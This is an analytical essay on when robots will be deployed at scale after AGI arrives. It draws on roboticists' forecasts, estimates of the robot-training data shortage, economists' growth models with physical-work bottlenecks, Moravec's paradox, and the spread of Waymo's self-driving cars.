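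The same argument is much weaker against mass deployment in general, because a company can fence off a walking robot or put it on wheels. Safety may also improve. A reader who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics commented on Brooks's post that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its fenced area in a factory, but Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

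### What Brooks predicts, and when

In spring 2025, Brooks predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also predicted that without new types of mechanical system, walking humanoids will remain "too unsafe to be in close proximity to real humans". He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

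Brooks concedes in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the hands of working robots may improve markedly in ten years and still be pathetic next to a person's. He also expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, or by about 2040, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. He expects many to have wheels, some to have one arm or three, and a lot to have two-fingered grippers or suction cups for hands. He thinks companies will still call them humanoids, much as "self-driving car" came to include taxis that rely on remote staff.

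None of these predictions assumes AGI, and Brooks doesn't estimate a lag. If AGI arrived in 2030 and his dates held, robots' hands would still be poor at least six years later, and plenty of robots would be in use after about ten years. But "plenty" could mean one million or 100 million, and AGI might well change the dates, for example by designing touch sensors and a way to encode their data.

Brooks's forecasts of dates deserve some weight because he has scored his 2018 predictions about robots, cars and spaceflight every year, and finds that he was slightly too optimistic overall. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone would bother with wheels when humanoids are about to take over.

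### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures the shortage of recordings in years. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. A rough check on text alone gives a similar answer. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read 126 million words a year and 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the amount of text that developers use to train a large language model.

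Robots need video together with the commands that moved each motor. Goldberg put the largest such dataset at about one year of recordings, which teams of people and robots had collected in slightly less than a year. At that pace, matching the language data would take

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

Goldberg uses this absurd result to show that the pace of data collection has to change. Collectors would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year if they doubled their output every year, and in the sixth if they raised it tenfold every year. Companies could also pay to close the gap. Collecting the missing 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages if operators earned $20 an hour. The largest technology companies could afford that, but they would also need tens of thousands of robots. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language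 models do, though Goldberg suspects that they need more.

Simulation would be the cheapest way around the problem. It already works well for flying, walking and backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations where a finger meets a surface are very hard to model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more hopeful. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and trial and error in simulation afterwards. AGI could help a great deal, since writing a better simulator is largely programming and physics work done at a computer, but this work would still require measurements of how real cloth, skin and cardboard behave.

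Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but says that computer vision can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Figure is betting that new video will be more useful. According to its *Introducing Index*, the company pays people in more than 100 countries to film themselves cooking, cleaning and working, and receives 4.9 years of footage every day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of footage would take about 56 years, or under seven months if the company achieves its planned hundredfold increase. The footage doesn't record touch, so if Figure's robots become dexterous mainly by learning from it, Brooks is wrong about what they need.

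Goldberg favours collecting data from robots that are already doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million parcels. It made them reliable enough to sell by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of where an arm should move. But data from parcel sorting lacks variety and is of little use for training a robot to do plumbing, for example. Goldberg expects such fleets to spread only gradually from one skill to similar ones.

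In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that humanoids won't be performing surgery or serving as butlers in two, five "or even 10 years", and that the skilled trades are safe for a long time. Like Brooks, he isn't assuming AGI.

The supply of data has grown since then. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, estimates that the whole industry has accumulated about 100,000 hours of robot data over the past few years, according to *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That is a little over 11 years of recordings, which he considers far too little. His company plans to put sensors on production-line workers and collect tens of millions of hours in two years. Thirty million hours would be about 3,400 years, which is a thirtieth of Goldberg's target but roughly 300 times Wang's estimate of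 the current supply.

### Levine's five years

Sergey Levine, who also teaches at Berkeley and co-founded the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, expects much faster progress. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine accepted five years as his median for a robot that can run a household by itself. The owner would tell it once to have dinner ready at six and do the laundry on Saturdays, and it would then work for six months or a year, shopping and looking up recipes as needed.

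Levine was reluctant to name a year and gave the figure only after Patel narrowed the range. He cared more about when robots would become useful enough for customers to want them at work. From then on, their daily work would produce data that improves the model, and the better model could take on more jobs, which would produce more data. He hoped that something would be in use within one or two years, and thought that within ten was very realistic.

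For this loop to work, robots have to learn from what happens on the job. Levine thinks they are well placed to do so because physical mistakes are easy to see. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and the robot can try again. People can also teach robots by talking to them. Once an earlier Physical Intelligence model had basic skills, staff improved it by standing beside the robot and telling it which dish to pick up next. Robots sometimes combine skills in ways nobody planned. For example, a laundry robot that had picked up two shirts by accident put one back in the bin before folding the other.

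Patel raised the same example as Lee, self-driving cars, which were impressive in demonstrations around 2009 but took well over a decade to reach the public. Levine answered that machine perception is much better now, and that language models supply some common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. He added that few people would let a child learn to drive alone, but many would let one wash the dishes and risk a broken plate. His comparison works for dishes and laundry, but less well for lifting patients or wiring a house, where a mistake can kill someone and the robot can't just try again.

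He is also less worried than Goldberg about the quantity of data. He estimated that his company has between a tenth and a hundredth as much data as developers use to train models on text and images together, though he warned that such comparisons are rough because one moment of robot experience closely resembles the next. He thinks the important question is how much data a robot needs before it can start doing useful work, since it will collect the rest while working.

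Levine's five-year forecast is about robots' skill. It doesn't assume AGI or cover how many robots there will be. When Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most manual work, Levine declined to estimate the share. If Levine is right about 2030, and the household robot counts as the working prototype in Lee's estimate, Lee's 10 to 20 years would put mass deployment between 2040 and 2050. A forecaster could therefore accept Levine's median, expect AGI in 2030 and still expect a long lag before mass deployment.

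### What practitioners said in 2026

Levine gave no new date in his May interview with Heater, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). He described his company's deployments as experiments. One robot had been folding boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another made lattes for the staff. But he thought the main difficulty was changing. Two years earlier, the company had struggled to get basic movements to work reliably. Now its robots could wash plates, and the trouble came when one dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without rewashing it. The same model had also managed nearly all of a set of household tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had chosen as too hard for current robots.

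If common sense is becoming the main obstacle, the lag should be shorter, because AGI would have common sense by definition. Levine's plate example supports the short-lag view, but it comes from a company that has chosen tasks its robots can nearly do.

By November, partners were using Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry and pack orders, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The company reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although it was trained on folding demonstrations only from much smaller, hobby-grade machines. If this kind of transfer works generally, it would shorten the lag, because a new type of robot could start work without years of its own recordings.

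Levine still considers reliability the greatest risk. In a later interview that 机器之心 excerpted in October, he said that someone using a chatbot can rephrase a question until the answer is good enough, but a robot loses most of its value if a person has to stand beside it. He said the remaining task, getting from 95% success to nearly 100%, is unsolved. A robot that succeeds at each step of a 20-step chore 95% of the time completes the whole chore without a fault only 36% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its faults, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole chore 90% of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes may therefore be as useful as learning to avoid them.

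Levine also said that robotics developers cannot yet count on getting a better model by adding more data and computing power, as developers of language models could. They are still looking for the right things to scale up. His five-year median is therefore less secure than a projection of an existing trend would be.

Other people in the industry have given similar or longer times. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" in two or three years, or in five to ten if progress is slow. Brooks quotes remarks from the Wall Street Journal in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of Weave Robotics, compares today's humanoids with the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He thinks the idea is right but the technology isn't ready. Smartphones showed that the idea behind the Newton was right, but more than a decade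 after its launch.

### Whether robots need human hands

Brooks's argument is about humanoids that replace people without any change to the job. A robot workforce could be large without meeting that standard. How much dexterity it would need depends on the work, and an economy that mainly builds more factories, mines, power plants and robots would not need most waiters, babysitters or lawyers. US data on what industries buy from one another, together with O*NET, a government database of the tasks in each occupation, give a rough breakdown of the labour it would still need.

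| Kind of task | Share of labour | How machines could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no body | More than half | AI keeps records and coordinates work remotely, or the task disappears |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | AI receives data from added sensors and sends control signals |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Fixed instruments or drones send readings to AI |
| Manual work | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and special-purpose machines |

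About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange parts and machines to suit a robot. Another 32% is outdoors, much of it coarse and heavy construction. The remaining 18%, about 6% of all labour in this economy, is mostly maintenance and repair. The breakdown depends on judgements about written task descriptions, and nobody has checked task by task what existing robots can do. It also leaves out nearly all care, cooking and cleaning, where robots would work close to the public, so it is better evidence about an industrial build-up than about widespread use of robots in homes.

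People with damaged or missing hands can do a lot without a normal sense of touch. Some amputees farm, weld and work on building sites with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers that the wearer opens and closes by pulling a cable with the shoulder. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can pick up a full glass without spilling it. If the numbness is permanent, they often learn to guide their hands by eye.

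Even the match experiment can support this side, because the woman did light the match, in roughly 28 seconds instead of seven. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 24 hours would do as much as a person does in six, which might be good enough if the robot were cheap and durable. But hook wearers still feel the tension in the cable and the forces in their arms, and they have a lifetime of experience with how objects behave. When a reader told Brooks about a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk, he replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object without looking.

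The case for crude hands therefore relies on intelligence to make up for poor hardware. AGI should have much of that intelligence, because remote work includes flying drones and operating machinery. An AI that could do all remote work would be able to control a robot at least as well as a human teleoperator, provided it reacted fast enough. Large models are currently too slow for fine adjustments, so developers pair them with smaller, faster models that control the movement. AGI could also supervise ordinary industrial arms, which today fail whenever something unexpected happens. If an arm worked correctly 99.9% of the time, the AI would only have to notice and correct the failures in the other 0.1%.

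Some jobs would remain hard to automate. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires in a car's wiring harness, but none can route the whole bundle, because cables bend unpredictably and almost every version is different. Repair is hard because breakdowns vary and the faulty part is often in a cramped space. The hardest repairs are those a mechanic does by feel, such as fastening a bolt inside a cabinet or a connector behind a flange. As a rough guess, a few per cent of this economy's tasks would be beyond any machine that engineers could build today, and a larger share could be automated only awkwardly.

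Engineers can remove many of these jobs from new plants by using plug-in modules, leaving room for robots to reach the cables, and swapping out broken units so that machines can repair them on a bench. In older buildings, people would have to keep doing these jobs for longer, but that wouldn't prevent a large expansion. If robots cut the human labour in each construction project to a tenth, the existing workforce could complete ten times as many projects, with people mostly doing the work that is hardest to automate.

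## Economists' reasons for a long or short lag

Economists have published very little about when robots will become common. They usually ask how much AI will add to output, and treat physical work as a possible limit on growth. Their estimates are easy to mistake for forecasts of the lag. For example, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. This is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. The essay gives no date for robots and no figure for the lag.

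### How Erdil gets to 20 years

Jobs that people could do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in American wages. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. He takes that sum as the revenue to expect once AI does all remote work, and calculates that the chip maker Nvidia would reach it in seven to eight years if its growth never slows.

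Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight doublings, or roughly one a year. Erdil doubts that this pace can last. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but it has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. He prefers a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling took one year, the second would take 17 months, the seventh would take eight and a half years, and all seven together would take 26 years. He gives only a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years.

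He had been too cautious about revenue before. In late 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years' time. By 2025, in a recorded conversation between Erdil and Barnett, he expected them to get there by 2028 or 2029. (Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, expected faster progress.)

The evidence from 2026 also suggests fast growth. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an August report estimating that official statistics have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points (about $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy), because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could widen to 2 points (about $600 billion) by 2028. Erdil's most pessimistic extrapolation, linear growth of about $80 billion a year in Nvidia's annual revenue, looks far too low by comparison. Another August report found that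 one in five American workers say AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor.

Erdil's second calculation uses computing power. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, humanity's 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the end of 2024, the equivalent of 4 million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy far more in 20 years:

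$10<sup>13</sup> a year × 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per dollar ÷ 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds a year ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second

That is more than ten times the total for all human brains. But the 8 billion people counted include children, pensioners and manual workers, and AI only has to replace people who work remotely. If there are 800 million remote workers, the threshold is a tenth as high, and AI would reach it about three doublings sooner.

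Even if Erdil's AGI date is right, it is a poor argument for a long lag, because a later AGI shortens the lag unless robots also come later. Erdil doubts that AI research alone will cause a sudden acceleration. He expects one only after AI has automated much of the economy and companies have reinvested the proceeds in chips, factories and other capital. In that case, robot makers would have had many years of heavy investment before AI could do the last of the remote jobs.

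If AGI arrived late, more chips would also be available to control robots. Erdil thinks AI loses its advantage in speed and cost as it takes on tasks closer to what evolution shaped people to do. If controlling a robot took as much computing power as a brain provides, 100 million robots would need 25 times the capacity of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. Erdil projects that 20 years later, the same number of robots would need about a thousandth of the computing power that $10 trillion a year could buy.

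In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil gave a median of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, and about 35 for economic growth above 5% a year. That five-year gap is the closest he comes to giving a lag, but 5% growth might require far fewer than 100 million robots. Barnett expected growth above 5% in 10 to 15 years. He was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would raise growth above 30%.

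### Moravec's paradox

Both men expect physical skills to be hard to automate and cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, have been harder for computers than reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could play draughts like an adult but couldn't see or move like a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it.

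Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that the paradox should apply to skills that are old and that helped animals survive and reproduce when they got better at them. Seeing and grasping meet both conditions. Communication is old but fails the second, because an animal gains little from communicating better than others can understand.

Skills that evolution has improved for a long time should also vary little from person to person. People differ enormously at chess, judging by the computing power computers needed to play it, which rose about 100,000-fold between matching a club player and matching a world champion. People differ much less at assembling flat-pack furniture, which Barnett suggests as a test for robots. They tend to think a skill is easy if nearly everyone has it, so they underestimate how hard it will be to automate.

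Erdil predicts that AI will take over scientific reasoning, programming, digital art and parts of senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He doesn't expect all in-person jobs to be automated late, since teachers and pharmacists need no unusual dexterity. He gives no dates, so his prediction is consistent with plumbing being automated two years after programming or 30 years after.

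One step in his argument even favours a short lag. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes can therefore specify only a body and a way of learning, and each child has to work out the details of tasks such as gripping a cup. If so, robots may be missing a fairly compact learning method, which AIs much better than people at research might discover. Robots would still need hands with good enough sensors to learn from, which is Brooks's objection.

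Barnett roughly estimated how long AI would take to master the remaining fields. AI mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such fields remain, including robotics, AI might master the last in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that developers had increased computing power about a billionfold during that period, or a thousandfold per field, and could manage only about one more thousandfold increase by 2030. If robotics comes last and needs another thousandfold increase after AI has mastered everything else, it would take five years with computing power growing fourfold a year, or ten with it doubling each year. Neither Barnett nor Erdil made this last calculation, which excludes the time needed to build the robots.

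Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would rate a broad sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, and check whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. He says researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, such as football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, or searching the web, which is the reverse. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, so they would see a pattern even if there were none.

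Narayanan also thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until deep learning made them far better at it around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance were older than Moravec's book, but researchers had only just begun to run them on graphics chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that progress will be slow.

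Narayanan's point about sampling is right for tasks in general, but forecasting the lag requires only the narrower claim that paid manual work is harder to automate than paid office work, which the record so far supports. His vision example is a stronger objection, because it shows that a skill can be hard to automate for decades and then stop being hard within a couple of years. The paradox is therefore a reason to expect mass robot deployment to come after AGI, but it can't support a lag of any particular length. Narayanan still doesn't expect robots to spread quickly, because he thinks even breakthrough technologies take a long time to deploy.

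### When physical work is the bottleneck

Economists' main argument for slow growth after AGI is that most production needs both thinking and physical work. Suppose that output *Y* depends on cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* as follows:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)

Cognitive and physical work both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then supplies more and more cognitive work while physical work stays the same. The table shows how output and the marginal product of each kind of work change. Marginal product is the extra output per unit from adding a little more of that work.

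| Cognitive work | Output | Marginal product of cognitive work | Marginal product of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

In this model, if AGI made cognitive work unlimited but robots didn't improve, output would double and then stop growing. But the marginal product of physical work would quadruple, so companies would have a strong incentive to build robots quickly.

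If pay followed marginal product, a manual job that had paid $20 an hour would pay $80. The hypothetical robot described earlier cost $22.50 an hour, mostly because it kept breaking down. Using it to replace a worker would lose money at the old wage but make a large profit at the new one. Higher pay would also make robots more expensive, since people have to mine the metal and assemble the parts. If pay made up half the robot's cost, a fourfold rise in pay would bring that cost to about $56 an hour, which is still well below $80.

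High pay for manual work makes mediocre robots worth buying, which favours a short lag. High pay doesn't by itself make robots able to do the work, though. Investors can pay for more factories, test rigs and data collection, but if no robot can wire a house, electricians will earn more.

The result depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the example, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, each kind of work limits what the other can achieve, but when it is above 1, enough of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

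In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett estimates what would happen if AI automated only remote work, which he puts at 34% of job tasks in the United States. In his pessimistic case, the elasticity is 0.5 and GDP roughly doubles. In a simplified calculation, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1/0.66, or 1.52. He also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs, which raises the supply of non-remote work from 66 to 83, a factor of 1.26. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.9. In his optimistic case, the elasticity is 10 and GDP grows more than tenfold.

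Barnett finds the optimistic case more likely. About a third of American workers went remote in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working. Studies of skilled and unskilled labour also suggest an elasticity of around 4. But the pandemic mainly showed that office workers could do their jobs from home while people in warehouses and hospitals kept going in. That is little evidence of whether a large increase in remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses. A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, argues that the growth from automating remote work alone could hit a ceiling, as it does whenever the elasticity is below 1.

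Barnett's optimistic case also gives companies less reason to replace manual workers. With physical work held fixed, its marginal product rises by a factor of

(*Y*<sub>after</sub> / *Y*<sub>before</sub>)<sup>1/σ</sup>

With an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling of output makes physical work four times as valuable, while with an elasticity of 10, even a tenfold rise in output makes it only 26% more valuable. The richer economy would have far more money to invest in robots but a less urgent need for them.

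### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that limit total output weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. They suppose that all the work a person could do on a computer earns a third of GDP, and that AI becomes infinitely productive at it. Output would then be multiplied by

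(1 / (1 − 1/3))<sup>0.3/0.7</sup> ≈ 1.19

Infinite cognitive work would raise GDP by only 19%. The gain would be 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75. Even in the 19% case, the workers and machines doing everything else would receive all the income, up from two-thirds. They would earn about 78% more, so the incentive to automate physical work would still be considerable.

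The two economists also simulate future economic growth. If automation continues much as it has across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would otherwise be. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

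These are forecasts of growth, and neither gives a date for robots. The paper comes closest to one when it lists tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. People could still be doing such tasks long after mass robot deployment, like the last few per cent of a job that Lee expects them to keep. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output in the model would rise to only about 3.6 times its original level, because people would still have to do the other 5%.

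The paper's historical measurements allow a rough guess at the lag. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If a robot did half as much manual work per dollar as a person when AGI arrived, and pay didn't change, the robot would catch up after about 19 years at the first rate and seven at the second. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it leaves out the time needed to build the robots. It also assumes that AGI wouldn't make robots improve faster than computers have, though forecasters who expect a short lag think it would.

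Critics think Jones and Tonetti are too cautious about the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses has growth of 13%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes weak links. Neither disagreement is specifically about robots, but machines that could do most physical work would remove many of the weak links at once.

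Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers a future in which AI and advanced robots can do every task. He expects most of the gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, stresses that American growth has stayed near 2% since the early 1970s, even though computing power has increased about 100-million-fold. The "decade or two" in the title refers to total economic growth, so it is not a forecast that robots will come 10 or 20 years after AGI.

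The same caution applies to the smaller estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points, which makes the ten-year totals about 1% and 7%. These figures are for AI's effect on the economy in the next few years and don't cover how long robots would take after AI could do all remote work. Erdil mentions that the economist William Nordhaus thinks transformative AI may be more than 100 years away, but that is an estimate of when the lag would start.

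### Kording and Marinescu on saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, address the question more directly because they treat physical and mental work separately. They argue that intelligence helps people and machines use their physical abilities well, but that this benefit runs out once those abilities are used almost perfectly. For example, a better recipe improves a meal, but somebody still has to cook it. Their shorter account for general readers, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compares this to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter couldn't reach every ball.

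Some economists expect AI to automate mental work before physical work because the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of robots. The cost of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. Large factories are also slow to build. American manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take about two years on average.

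The price of robots is weaker evidence for a long lag than it seems. A robot arm costs $20,000, already less than a year's pay for a worker in a rich country, but the world has only about 5 million industrial robots. Most companies that don't buy robots are probably put off by how little they can do and how much they cost to install and program. If AGI solved those problems, orders could rise sharply without any further fall in price.

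In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, displaced office workers move into physical jobs. Wages first rise, because better planning and design make physical work more productive, and may later fall as too many people share too few machines. Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical capital to keep wages up. That works for tools that help workers, but investing in robots that can do the whole job could push wages down.

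Kording and Marinescu's results depend on physical capacity staying fixed or growing slowly while AI improves. This assumption is reasonable for a few years, but it leaves out mass robot deployment, the event that a forecaster of the lag wants to date. A reader of the shorter article objected that a very capable AI could design robots and the factories to make them. The model has no mechanism for this, so it can show how a long lag would affect wages and output, but not that the lag will be long.

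### Models that leave out the robots

Other economists skip the lag by assuming that AI can do physical work too. Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In his model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, output grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The model describes the long run, and his summary gives no dates. If AGI means only AI that can do a remote worker's job, the whole lag could pass before his starting assumption holds.

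*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats robots as physical capital that needs instructions from either people or AI. On this view, AGI could supply the instructions immediately, and output would then depend on the number of suitable machines. Manufacturing would be the slow step, provided the robots' hardware was good enough.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, on which Kording and Marinescu build, ranks tasks by complexity and has machines take over increasingly complex tasks. It applies the same rules to the whole economy, so a plumber's task and an accountant's differ only in complexity.

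*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of how investment in AI leads to automation and growth, works in a similar way. Users choose how much computing power AI needs to do every task, and how far below that level the share of tasks it can do begins to rise. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks. If AI can do 10% of tasks at the lower point and full automation takes 10,000 times as much computing power, then AI with a hundredth of the computing power needed for full automation can do 55% of tasks. Another hundredfold increase automates the rest, including all the manual work.

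The GATE model makes it costly to expand physical capital quickly, but it has no separate stage for learning physical skills or building robots, so explosive growth in the model does not show that the lag will be short. The GATE team acknowledges that the distinction between manual and cognitive tasks is probably important, and that data from the physical world can be especially expensive. The team left the distinction out because it would have made the model slower to run, and because there are no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would carry them out.

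## How long earlier machines took to spread

Many people expect a long lag because new machines have usually spread slowly. The fullest version of this argument comes from Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
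- Hype spreads within months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advert for AI agents, and a year later nearly every AI advert on the buses was for them.
- Deployment at scale, counted from a well-engineered product, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment, as it did with home electricity, air travel and shipping containers.

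His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions appeared about 15 years later, work on a free version called Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. A shortage of factories can't explain this delay. Some companies wait to see how a new system works for others, and some don't want to change how they do business. Robot makers would meet the same reluctance and also need factories.

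Taken literally, the third time scale puts mass robot deployment more than 20 years after the first well-engineered general-purpose robot. This is an inference from Brooks's time scale, which, like his other forecasts, doesn't assume AGI. Because 100 million robots could be at work long before they had finished changing the economy, the 50 years is not an estimate of the lag.

### Self-driving cars

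Brooks's main example from robotics is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk that showed one driving on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, persuaded many people that such cars could be practical. In 2012 he rode safely on Highway 101 in a forerunner of today's Waymo cars. Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week by May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

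Company leaders expected driverless cars much sooner. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none has come true. By his strict standard, a car that sometimes gets help from a remote worker isn't driverless. By a looser standard, his own 2018 forecast was too pessimistic. He predicted that no large American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but he concedes that Waymo had something that looked and felt like one in San Francisco eight years early.

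*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and plans to add 15 more. Brooks writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, but that figure is probably the size of its national fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of just over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and at least 3,600 nationwide. The United States has about 260 million cars, so roughly one in 65,000 is a Waymo.

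Waymo's weekly rides rose 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, reaching 250,000. eWeek suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026, but in February Waymo reported just over 400,000. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts about 357,000 weekly rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. California has somewhat more than half of the fleet, so the national weekly total was probably above half a million.

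Waymo's cars still need human help. In California, remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides between July and September, or once every 200 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

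Waymo's cars have a good safety record. By the company's own count, they had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026.

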